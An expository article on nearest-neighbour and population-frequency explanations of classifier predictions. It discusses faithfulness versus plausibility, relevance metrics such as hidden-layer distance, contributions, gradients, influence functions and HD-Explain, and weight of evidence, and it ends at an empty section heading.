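# Nearest-neighbour and population-frequency explanations of classifier predictions

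## What are these explanations, and what would it take for them to reveal a model's reasoning?

Case-based and frequency explanations are two ways to account for a classifier's output. A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a tumour, or "will repay" or "will default" for a borrower. A case-based explanation consists of examples from the classifier's training data, chosen because they resemble the input, along with the class of each. A frequency explanation consists of statistics, such as the share of people in the borrower's age group who defaulted. Some user studies call frequency explanations "demographic". People need little training in statistics to read either kind, and a developer who has the data can add either to almost any classifier.

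A classifier learns from training cases, each consisting of an input and a label, the class recorded for that input. The properties that describe an input, such as age or income, are its features. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. If each possible input is a point in a space whose dimensions are the features, the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns the input into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Two inputs that are far apart in the original features may be close together in a representation.

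Much of the interest in explanations is legal. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) identified four styles of explanation that might satisfy such rules, including case-based and demographic ones. In their case-based example, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium and tells her about a previous customer, Claire, of similar age and driving habits, who had an accident the following year. Sarah, Claire and the insurer's model are fictional. Binns and colleagues studied how fair people find such decisions and set aside how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic.

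### One classifier and two explanations of it

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) reused the four templates and wrote programs to fill them in from a working classifier. Their data set covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is known mainly through COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' likelihood of reoffending. The researchers trained their own simple classifier instead. It predicts whether a person will reoffend from five features: race (they kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants), age in five bands, whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanour, the number of prior convictions in five bands, and whether the person has any juvenile convictions. They trained it on 4,222 cases and tested it on another 1,056, and its accuracy was 67.1%.

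The model is a logistic regression, which is to say that it adds up weights. Every category of every feature has one, and a defendant's score is

s = b + w(race) + w(age) + w(charge) + w(priors) + w(juvenile)

where b is a constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability of reoffending, and the model predicts "will reoffend" when p exceeds one half, which happens exactly when s exceeds zero. The decision boundary is where s equals zero. One category of each feature serves as a baseline with weight zero, so that eleven weights and the constant remain: twelve numbers in all. After training, these twelve numbers are the whole classifier, and working out a prediction involves no training case at all.

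*The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) gives an example of a case-based explanation for a defendant called Iliana: the training set "contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana", 6 of whom (60%) reoffended. To produce this text, the program searches the training data for the cases nearest to Iliana in the five features. It often finds exact matches because the features allow only 2 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 200 different profiles, with an average of about 21 training cases per profile. If there are exact matches, the program prints the percentage of them whose label agrees with the prediction, which is sometimes below 50%. If there are none, it prints the features and label of the single nearest case.

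The frequency text covers one feature at a time. For each category of a feature, the program prints the percentage of training cases in that category whose label matches the prediction. When the prediction is "will not reoffend", for example, the text says that "54% of those with 0 juvenile priors did NOT reoffend", compared with 25% of those with at least one. Every defendant who receives that prediction gets the same figures. Defendants predicted to reoffend get the complements, 46% and 75%.

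Both programs need the training data, and the case-based one also needs the defendant's features. Each takes only the predicted class from the classifier, which determines which label to count. Neither explanation uses any of the twelve numbers.

The remaining two templates are input-influence and sensitivity explanations. The first shows the weights as rows of plus and minus signs. The second changes the defendant's features one at a time and lists the changes that would flip the prediction. Dodge describes the contrast geometrically, saying that an explanation can draw on the decision boundary, the input, or the training data. A case-based explanation relates the input to the training data and makes essentially no use of the boundary. A demographic explanation, in Dodge's phrase, uses so much of the data "as to insinuate the location" of the boundary. Its percentages suggest where the boundary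 should lie if the model has learned the data well, but a reader has to trust that it has.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticise researchers for conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model produced its output. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds, whether or not the model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Such an explanation gives the judge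 grounds for relying on the prediction that are unrelated to how the model produced it. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that it can also look like principled reasoning while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither users' judgements of an explanation nor its usefulness to them can show whether it is faithful. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's process, because if they understood the process they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answer by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better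 decisions, although by design the highlights have no connection with how the model works. User studies can still measure other things, such as perceived fairness. In studies by Binns and colleagues and Dodge and colleagues, participants tended to find case-based explanations less fair than the alternatives.

An older pair of terms, soundness and completeness, distinguishes errors in an explanation from omissions. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it truthfully describes the underlying system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of that system. They studied a music recommender that found artists through the 15 listeners most similar to the user, then chose songs by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees. To lower soundness, they explained the choice of songs with a single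 tree derived to approximate the 100, or with an even simpler tree that used only one feature. To lower completeness, they showed users only 5 or 10 of the 15 listeners, among other omissions.

Iliana's explanation does not fit this scheme well. It is true of the training data, but soundness concerns whether an explanation is true of the underlying system. This one would be true of the system only if the classifier compared defendants with identical predecessors, which a logistic regression does not do. Dodge and colleagues therefore rank the case-based style as the least sound of their four. Dodge later called it a bad idea to use case-based explanations at all unless the classifier itself decides by nearest neighbours or a similar method.

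This standard may be too strict for explanations that approximate the model. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the model. This argument gives less support to a text that uses only the model's answer.

### Describing, justifying and showing how

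Another way to be generous to case-based explanations is to ask less of them. Dodge retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, answered that that was where the money was. This reply describes the context of the act. "I wanted the money in the bank" would show how Sutton came to rob banks. To justify the act, he would have to give a reason why robbing banks was a good thing for him to want to do.

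In Iliana's case, the description is that ten people had the same profile and six of them reoffended. An account of how the classifier reached its answer would be that Iliana's weights and the constant add up to more than zero. A justification would be a reason to think the prediction is good. Dodge's claim that case-based explanations only describe seems too strict, and Dodge and colleagues had earlier written that this style of explanation is an attempt to justify the decision. If six in ten people with exactly Iliana's profile reoffended, that is some reason to expect Iliana to reoffend, but a weak one, since with ten cases the standard error on the 60% is about 15 percentage points.

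Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, a reply to Dodge, draws a more useful distinction. Showing earlier cases can give assurance about the outcome if the cases are reliable and similar problems tend to have similar solutions. It gives no assurance about the process unless the rule that picks the cases relies on the same factors as the system being explained. This distinction is easy to miss in practice. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which concerns malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, retrieves the five nearest training cases for each component. On average, 96.51% of the neighbours' classes match the prediction, and the paper treats high agreement as "trustworthy justification". The paper presents its classifier as one that works by nearest neighbours, so there is some reason to consider the neighbours part of the process too. If the classifier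 were a logistic regression, the same percentage would support only its prediction.

### Three questions

The stronger ambition, that similar cases should show how the model represents the input, is also old. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a trained model. It classes explanation by example as post-hoc and credits the method to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. The method takes the representation that a hidden layer of a trained neural network computes for the input and finds the training cases with the nearest representations. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations often leave the workings of the model obscure and can be plausible but misleading.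 Yet the paper's illustration makes a stronger claim, that a tumour is classified as malignant "because to the model it looks a lot like these ...".

That sentence contains three claims. "To the model" implies that the likeness belongs to this model and is more than a fact about the tumours. "Because" implies that the other tumours had a part in producing the answer. And "looks like" implies that the shared features are ones the model goes by. Any of these could be false while the others hold, so it is better to test them separately:

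1. Does the explanation depend on the model? Replace the classifier with one that works differently, keep the data and the prediction as they were, and see whether the explanation changes.
2. Did the cited cases shape the prediction in training? Remove them, train the model again, and see how far the prediction moves. This is the retraining effect.
3. Does the model use the cited features when it predicts? Change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. This is an intervention.

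For the reoffending classifier, the list of the two programs' inputs nearly settles the first question. The second is less obvious. Iliana's ten doubles helped set the weights, but so did the other 4,212 training cases, including people quite unlike Iliana, because everyone with a felony charge affects the same felony weight. Finding out how much the ten doubles mattered would require retraining the classifier without them.

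Dodge and colleagues addressed the third question with an intervention. They switched the race of defendants, left everything else unchanged, and found 23 whose prediction flipped. The model's average confidence in those cases was 52%, and it never exceeded 54%. This is consistent with the model's weight on race, which was 0.177. Switching race can flip a prediction only if the score lies within 0.177 of zero, and a score of 0.177 corresponds to a probability of about 54.4%. So the model uses race weakly, but enough to change predictions for some people near the decision boundary. Percentages of reoffending by race could not have established this, because they describe the Broward County data and would be the same if the model's weight on race were zero.

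There are other tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the same explanation can be faithful by one criterion and unfaithful by another. Case-based explanation is a stark example. Jacovi and Goldberg find that one assumption behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions is unfaithful. A search for neighbours in the original features always passes this test, because it ignores the model. But the assumption is hard to believe here, because a table with 200 rows, one verdict for each profile, could reproduce every prediction of the logistic regression without adding up any weights.

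*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models that explain their own answers, proposes a more practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Iliana's ten doubles do badly by this standard because they don't indicate what the classifier would predict if she had one more conviction. The figures of 54% and 25% do better. They suggest that a juvenile conviction pushes the prediction towards reoffending, which may well be right. If so, it is because the model learned the pattern in the data that the figures describe. But the figures were not checked against the model, so only an intervention would show whether they predict its behaviour reliably or by luck.

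If a model has only twelve weights, one can inspect them to check which explanation is right. This isn't possible with a large neural network, and Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers must instead assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. What a nearest-neighbour explanation reveals also depends heavily on where one searches for similar cases. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) explain in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that distances between the original inputs are mostly informative about the data, whereas distances between representations at least involve the model.

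## How does a method decide which training cases are similar?

Nearly every method for retrieving similar cases follows the same procedure, which *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets out. It starts from a query, the input whose classification needs explaining, together with the class the classifier predicted for it. A program computes a score R(query, case) for every training case and returns the one or few cases with the highest scores. The function R is the relevance metric. Methods differ mostly in this function, particularly in how much of the classifier it uses.

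### Distances between inputs and between representations

The simplest metric is the Euclidean distance between the original inputs,

d(x, x′) = √[(x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)² + …]

with a minus sign in front, so that the nearest case gets the highest score. A common alternative is the cosine, which is the dot product of x and x′ divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only directions: two documents with the same proportions of words have a cosine of 1 even if one is ten times longer. Neither formula contains anything from the classifier, and Hanawa and colleagues include them only as naive baselines. They do depend on choices by whoever prepared the data. If income is in dollars and age in years, income will all but decide which borrowers are neighbours, and recording it in thousands of dollars could change the answer.

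A method can take the model into account by replacing each input x with h(x), its representation in a hidden layer, and measuring the distance or cosine similarity between representations. The last hidden layer is the usual choice because the network computes its output from that layer alone, so two inputs with nearly identical representations there get nearly the same output. Closeness in the original features is a much weaker guarantee of similar outputs, since the earlier layers can map nearby inputs to distant representations.

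The nearest training case can change when distance is measured in a network's hidden layer instead of in the original features. Suppose the query is the point (0, 0) and there are two training cases, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 2). In the original features A is nearer, at a distance of 1 against 2. Now suppose the hidden layer turns each input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, 0.2x₂), which stretches the first feature and shrinks the second. The query stays at (0, 0), A moves to (3, 0) and B moves to (0, 0.4), so B is now nearer, at 0.4 against 3. If A and B have different labels, the two searches return cases from different classes.

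Distance in the representation may still not capture the similarity that matters for the output. Suppose the output layer multiplies the first hidden number by 0.1 and the second by 10, then adds the results. The query scores 0, A scores 0.3 and B scores 4. B was close to the query in the representation, but the output layer greatly magnifies the small gap between them. Researchers use the term "contributions" for the multiplied numbers that add up to the score. If one measures distance between contributions, A is again the nearest case, at a distance of 0.3, compared with 4 for B.

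### From Caruana's network to twin systems

Caruana and colleagues, whose 1999 paper Lipton credits with the method, used a trained neural network to measure the distance between cases. The network predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and the distance between two patients was the Euclidean distance between their hidden-layer representations, as Keane and Kenny describe in their 2019 survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. Reviews regularly cite the 1999 paper as *the* paper on case-based explanation, although it included no detailed results or user trials.

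At about the same time, a South Korean group instead kept the original features and gave each one a weight. One of their measures, sensitivity, is how much the network's prediction changes, on average across the training set, when a feature is set to zero. The search for neighbours then counts differences in each feature according to its weight, so features with little effect on the network's predictions hardly matter. These weights are global, meaning they are the same for every query.

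Global weights are a poor fit for a model in which a feature matters in some regions but not in others. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) therefore computes new weights for each query. The program alters the query's features one at a time and gets the model's prediction for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the query counting most, and uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight when searching the real training data. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

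Their demonstration used a network that predicts blood alcohol, a number rather than a class. For a man of 79 kg who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The program retrieved a man of 70 kg who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21, and its text attributed the lower level to the longer time and the smaller amount. For someone who had drunk nothing, the program found that only the amount mattered, which is right because body weight doesn't affect the blood alcohol of a person who hasn't had a drink. A single set of global weights therefore couldn't fit both cases.

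Kenny and Keane, who also wrote the survey, gave the approach its current name and its most thorough test. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) defines a twin system as a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the same training data. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the training cases closest to it, supplies the explanations. A set of feature weights taken from the network links the two.

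Kenny and Keane argue that the best basis for the search is the contributions. In a linear model the contribution of feature i is

cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

and the distance between two cases is the Euclidean distance between their lists of contributions. In the reoffending classifier, for example, two defendants who differ only in race would be 0.177 apart, since that is the weight on race. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with existing techniques that trace an output back through the layers and divide it up among the inputs. The technique that did best is called DeepLIFT.

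To test the twins, they measured agreement, the share of test inputs to which the network and its nearest-neighbour twin assign the same class. They chose data sets on which an unweighted neighbour search did relatively badly and a network did better. If the weights captured what the network had learned, adding them to the neighbour search should close the gap. They also removed every training case that the network misclassified. The table gives the results for seven tabular data sets, where "local linear model" is an updated version of Nugent and Cunningham's method.

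| Data set | Classes | Unweighted search | Local linear model | Contributions (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | several | 0.812 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | several | 0.988 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | several | 0.790 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | two | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | two | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | two | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
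| Breast cancer | two | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

Three kinds of global weights averaged between 0.944 and 0.954, slightly better than the local linear model. In a second experiment, on images, the unweighted search used distances in a hidden layer, which is essentially Caruana's method. The unweighted search agreed with the network on 81% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the search by contributions agreed on 99.7%. With features from a much larger network, the figures were 70% and 98%. The search by contributions also needs little computing time. Computing contributions for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took under two hours on a laptop, and finding the neighbours of a new image then took less than a twentieth of a second.

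These figures should be discounted somewhat. Once the misclassified cases are removed, every remaining label is also the network's own prediction, so the neighbours' labels are the network's outputs. (With those cases left in, agreement was lower, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed.) More seriously, for networks with one output per class, the program computes contributions to the *predicted* class, and each class has its own weights. Two images on either side of the decision boundary therefore get contributions from different sets of weights, and these contributions can be far apart even when the images' representations are nearly identical. The lists of contributions thus contain information about the prediction before the search for neighbours begins.

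Perfect agreement appears only in the data sets with several classes, which is probably not a coincidence. Kenny and Keane suggest the extra weights as a possible reason. With two classes, the network has a single output and there is no such leak. The gains over an unweighted search on the two-class data sets are respectable but less striking, ranging from 0.004 to 0.088. Kenny and Keane make a modest claim for their approach, placing it much closer to justification than to transparency.

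### Gradients and influence functions

The metrics so far compare what a finished model computes for two inputs. Another family compares how two cases would pull on the model's parameters in training. The loss on a case is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the case's label, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient g of this loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training on a case moves the parameters against its gradient. If the gradients of two cases point the same way, a small training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. This suggests the metric

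R = cos(g(query), g(case))

where the query's gradient uses the predicted class in place of the unknown true label. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this metric on the basis of their comparative tests.

Although the gradient involves every parameter, this metric doesn't reveal much about a simple model. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the input multiplied by a single number, whose sign depends on the label and whose size depends on how wrong the model is. The cosine ignores size, so it equals the cosine of the two raw inputs, with its sign reversed if the labels differ. For the reoffending classifier, all twelve numbers would affect the metric only by determining the predicted class. Similarly, for the output layer of a neural network with two classes, the cosine of the gradients equals the cosine of the last-layer representations, again with the sign reversed if the labels differ.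 So part of what the gradient adds to a representation is a check on whether the labels match.

Influence functions estimate how the loss on the query would change if a given case had been absent from training. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Retraining the model once for each case would be too slow, so they estimate this change step by step.

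1. Give the case a slightly larger weight, ε, in the average loss that training minimises.
2. Work out how the best parameters move. Per unit of ε they move by −H⁻¹g(case). Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises when the parameters leave their trained values.
3. Convert this movement into a change in the query's loss by multiplying it by g(query).
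4. Removing one of n cases amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the query's loss changes by about (1/n) g(query)ᵀH⁻¹g(case).

A positive value means that removing the case would increase the loss, so the case supports the prediction. The relevance metric is the same expression without the 1/n. It differs from a plain dot product of gradients only in H⁻¹, which depends on the rest of the training data. If the loss on the other cases hardly depends on some combination of parameters, a single case can shift that combination a long way.

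Koh and Liang illustrate the difference between influence and ordinary similarity with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 counts as helpful to a test 7 when similarity is measured by a raw dot product. The influence scores show that many training 7s are harmful, meaning that the classifier becomes more confident that the test image is a 7 when one of them is removed.

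The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression for all ten digits by removing each of the 500 highest-scoring cases in turn and retraining. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. Deep networks generally violate both assumptions, and Poché and colleagues report that later researchers found the estimates fragile for these networks.

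A case can also have a high influence score without resembling the query. Cases that the model fits badly have large gradients, so a few outliers may appear as explanations for many unrelated predictions. A variant called relative influence reduces this problem by dividing out the size of the gradients, as cosine similarity does.

### HD-Explain

Computing and storing gradients over all parameters takes a lot of time and memory. ResNet-18, a modest-sized image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so researchers often restrict the calculation to its last layer. *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) introduces HD-Explain, a method that uses no parameter gradients. It describes each case a by a list s(a) with two parts. The first is the gradient of the log-probability of the case's class with respect to the *input*, which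 shows how small changes to each pixel would make that class more or less likely. The second is the log-probability of every class. For a CIFAR-10 image, the list has 3,082 numbers, one for each of 3,072 pixel values and 10 classes.

The relevance of training case b to query a is

κ(a, b) = k(a, b) s(a)·s(b) + s(b)·∇ₐk + s(a)·∇_b k + trace(∇ₐ∇_b k)

where k(a, b) = exp(−γ|a − b|²) measures how close the two cases are in their raw inputs and labels, falling from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, and ∇ stands for its derivatives. The formula comes from the kernelized Stein discrepancy, a measure of the mismatch between a data set and a probability distribution, which one obtains by averaging κ over pairs of data points. Sarvmaili and colleagues argue that training reduces this mismatch between the model and its data, and that κ therefore captures how strongly two cases are related under the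 model. They make two simplifications on the way, treating the inputs as uniformly distributed over the data set and the class labels as continuous quantities.

Only s comes from the model. With this choice of k, all four terms are multiples of k(a, b), so unless γ is very small, an image far from the query in raw pixels will score close to zero whatever the model computes for it.

In their main test, Sarvmaili and colleagues added slight noise to training images, used the results as queries, and counted a hit when a method returned the original image. HD-Explain did so more than 80% of the time, while influence functions and two related methods, all restricted to the last layer, did so 10% of the time or less. The competing methods also tended to return the same few cases for every query of a class, which is a weakness when explaining a single prediction. But a plain pixel-by-pixel search,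 which ignores the model, would almost certainly find the original of a slightly noisy copy too, and the comparison didn't include one. When the researchers instead flipped images from left to right, which changes the pixels but not the content, HD-Explain's hit rate dropped. The drop was smaller for a version that works on the last layer. The test is therefore good evidence that HD-Explain is precise, but much weaker evidence that its precision comes from the model.

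### Beyond the nearest case

A more distant case can be more useful to show than the nearest one. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue for choosing cases by how well they serve as explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000. The refusal is easier to justify with a previous applicant who was otherwise similar but defaulted while earning £40,000 than with one who defaulted while earning £30,500. The £40,000 case lies between the query and the decision boundary. Such explanations have the form "even if", and *Even if Explanations* (2023) proposes an extreme version, which looks for the case of the same class that is furthest from the query on one key feature and differs little on the others.

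A method can also retrieve the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest case of a different class. Papers define "different class" in different ways. *DisCERN* (2021) takes the training case x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among those whose class label y′ differs from the query's class y. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) requires a different *prediction*, and *NICE* (2021) requires a different prediction that is also correct.

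Whether an unlike neighbour is chosen by its label or by its predicted class affects what a reader can infer about the model. If it is chosen by label, the classifier may have put it in the same class as the query, whereas a different predicted class means the decision boundary must lie between the two. In one example from Kenny and Keane, the query is a handwritten 4 and its nearest unlike neighbour is a 9, which suggests that the network distinguishes them by the gap at the top of the 4.

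Real neighbours of this kind are always plausible because they are actual cases, but Poché and colleagues note that good ones are rare, because in most data sets no case differs from the query in just one or two features. They add that a straight line between two cases can cross the boundary several times, so the pair may oversimplify it. The algorithm in *NICE* addresses the shortage of good neighbours by copying feature values from the neighbour into the query until the prediction changes. The result differs from the query in fewer features than the neighbour does, but it is usually no longer a real case.

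Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, select training cases that are typical of the predicted class rather than nearest to the query. They worked with handwritten digits in the Kannada script, which their participants couldn't read. Their program finds the image regions that matter most to the network for each digit, computes the digit's median image, and ranks the training images of the predicted class by how closely they match the median in those regions. The selected cases were farther from the query than ordinary neighbours (6.87 against 4.92 on average) but closer to the median (4.14 against 5.55). The ranking formula uses the predicted class but not the query, so unless the program first narrows the candidates to the query's neighbours, every image classified as a 4 would come with the same three cases. Such cases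 could well help people recognise a typical 4, but they reveal little about how the network handled a particular image.

A further problem arises when a method returns several cases, because the top five are often near-copies of one another. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) address this in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* by scoring whole sets of cases. The score of a set is the amount by which uncertainty about the query's output would rise if the set were missing from the training data. To calculate it, they approximate the trained network by a simpler statistical model in which the similarity of two inputs, k(x, x′), is the dot product of the gradients of the network's *output* with respect to its parameters. The quicker of their two versions builds the set one case at a time, and the first choice is the case with the highest value of

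k(case, query)² / (σ² + k(case, case))

where σ² is the assumed noise in the data. After each choice the program recalculates the similarities, and a near-copy of a chosen case then scores low because it would remove little of the uncertainty that is left. With a further approximation, each step becomes a nearest-neighbour search in a database of gradients, which makes the method practical for large training sets. The price is that labels play no part in the score. A case that pulls the output away from the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it.

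*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) also starts from the premise that the most influential cases are not necessarily the most useful to a reader. It rates a small selection of training cases by how accurately their gradients can together reconstruct the query's gradient.

None of these methods identifies what the retrieved cases have in common with the query. Poché and colleagues point out that if a retrieved case and the query are both red and round, a person may assume the model uses colour when it uses shape. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, try to address this by tracing a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. In their experiments, this exposed cases, missed by conventional methods, where a classifier had learned to rely on an irrelevant patch in the training images.

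## How are feature frequencies turned into an explanation?

A frequency explanation names the feature it is about, which a list of similar cases doesn't, but its percentages are easy to misread. Consider a spam filter whose training data consist of 1,000 emails, some of which contain the word "invoice":

| | Spam | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "invoice" | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Without "invoice" | 280 | 540 | 820 |
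| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

P(invoice | spam) is the share of spam that contains "invoice", which is 30% (120 of 400 emails). P(spam | invoice) is the share of emails containing "invoice" that are spam, which is 67% (120 of 180). The template of Dodge and colleagues prints the second kind of share, the percentage of people with a feature who fall in a class.

Unlike P(invoice | spam), P(spam | invoice) depends on how common spam is. Suppose the filter moves to a company that receives 40 spam emails for every 600 others, and the senders write as before. Then 12 of the 40 spam emails contain "invoice" (30%), as do 60 of the 600 others (10%). The word is as typical of spam as before, but only 12 of the 72 emails that contain it are spam (17%).

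### Weight of evidence

Bayes' rule connects the two percentages:

P(spam | invoice) = P(invoice | spam) × P(spam) / P(invoice)

The same rule holds for other emails. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(invoice) and leaves

P(spam | invoice) / P(other | invoice) = [P(spam) / P(other)] × [P(invoice | spam) / P(invoice | other)]

The left side is the odds of spam for an email that contains the word. On the right are the prior odds, which are 400/600 or 2/3, and the ratio of 30% to 10%, which is 3. Their product is 2, and odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 67%, as the table shows. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

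0.69 = −0.41 + 1.10

The last number, log 3, is the weight of evidence of "invoice" for spam. A positive weight raises the odds of the class, a negative weight lowers them, and a weight of zero leaves them unchanged. The absence of the word also has a weight, log(70%/90%) = −0.25, which lowers the probability of spam from 40% to 34%. In the company with little spam, the weight of "invoice" would still be 1.10, but the starting log odds would be −2.71 instead of −0.41.

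Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credit the statistician I. J. Good with popularising it. They give users a rule of thumb: a weight below 1.15 is "not worth mentioning", one above 2.3 is strong and one above 4.61 is decisive. These labels deserve some caution, because the weight of "invoice" is just below 1.15 even though the word raises the probability of spam from 40% to 67%.

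### Adding weights together

Emails contain many words, and an explanation has to combine their weights. Probability theory permits this without any assumption, provided that each new weight takes account of the features already counted:

weight(invoice and payment) = weight(invoice) + weight(payment | invoice)

The last term compares how often "payment" occurs in spam and in other emails, looking only at emails that contain "invoice". With thirty words there are about a billion combinations, most of which never occur in the training data. Programs therefore often calculate each word's weight as if it were the only word. This is correct if the words occur independently within each class, so that spam with "invoice" is no more likely than other spam to contain "payment".

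Now suppose "payment" occurs in exactly the same emails as "invoice". Its plain weight is also 1.10, and adding both weights gives −0.41 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 1.79, or odds of 6 to 1 and a probability of 86%. But the correct probability is still 67%, because these are the same 180 emails as before. The second term should be zero, because an email that contains "invoice" always contains "payment", whether or not it is spam.

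Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use a pair of duplicate features to show that correcting for overlap creates a problem of its own. They define a feature's conditional weight as the evidence it adds when all the other features are already known. With duplicates, each feature adds nothing to the other, so both get a weight of zero. One can instead reveal the features in some order, or average over all orders, which is the idea behind a quantity called the Shapley value. For the two words the results are:

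| Method | "Invoice" | "Payment" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Each word given the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Invoice" first, then "payment" | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average over both orders | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

The weights must sum to 1.10 to give the right probability, and how to divide that sum between the words is a matter of convention. Conditional weights can also add up to too much. If two features are informative only in combination, removing either one removes all the information, so each gets the full weight and the sum is twice what it should be.

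In credit scoring, this kind of overlap can greatly reduce a feature's weight. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated loan applications, using less than 20% of one's available credit had a plain weight of −1.71, which is strong evidence against default. Given the rest of the applicant's record, the weight averaged only −0.49 for people with established credit files and −0.12 for those with files less than four years old. Low use of credit suggests that a person is not under financial stress, but payment history and recent credit applications already contain much of that information.

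Whether double counting makes an explanation wrong depends on the classifier. A naive Bayes classifier adds plain weights to the log of the prior odds. It would give the 180 emails a probability of 86%, so two weights of 1.10 would describe the classifier accurately but be misleading about the emails. A logistic regression fits all its weights together and would arrive at about 67%, so the same explanation would misdescribe the regression. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that a logistic regression determines the total weight of evidence for an input, which is the score minus the log of the prior odds. It doesn't determine how much of the total belongs to each feature unless one assumes independence again.

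Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, work through a naive Bayes classifier that guesses whether a radio listener is young or older from whether the person likes each of four stations. Only 10% of listeners are young. For someone who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, the log odds of being young are

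−2.20 + 3.46 + 2.94 − 2.83 + 1.16 = 2.53

where −2.20 comes from the prior odds and the rest are the weights of the four answers in order. That is a probability of about 93%. Marques-Silva and colleagues then look for the smallest set of answers that guarantees the prediction. Liking station 1 and not liking station 2 are enough, since the sum stays just above zero even if the other two answers are as unfavourable as possible. The answer about station 3 has a large negative weight, but it is already the unfavourable one, so changing it could only strengthen the prediction.

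### A framework and its user test

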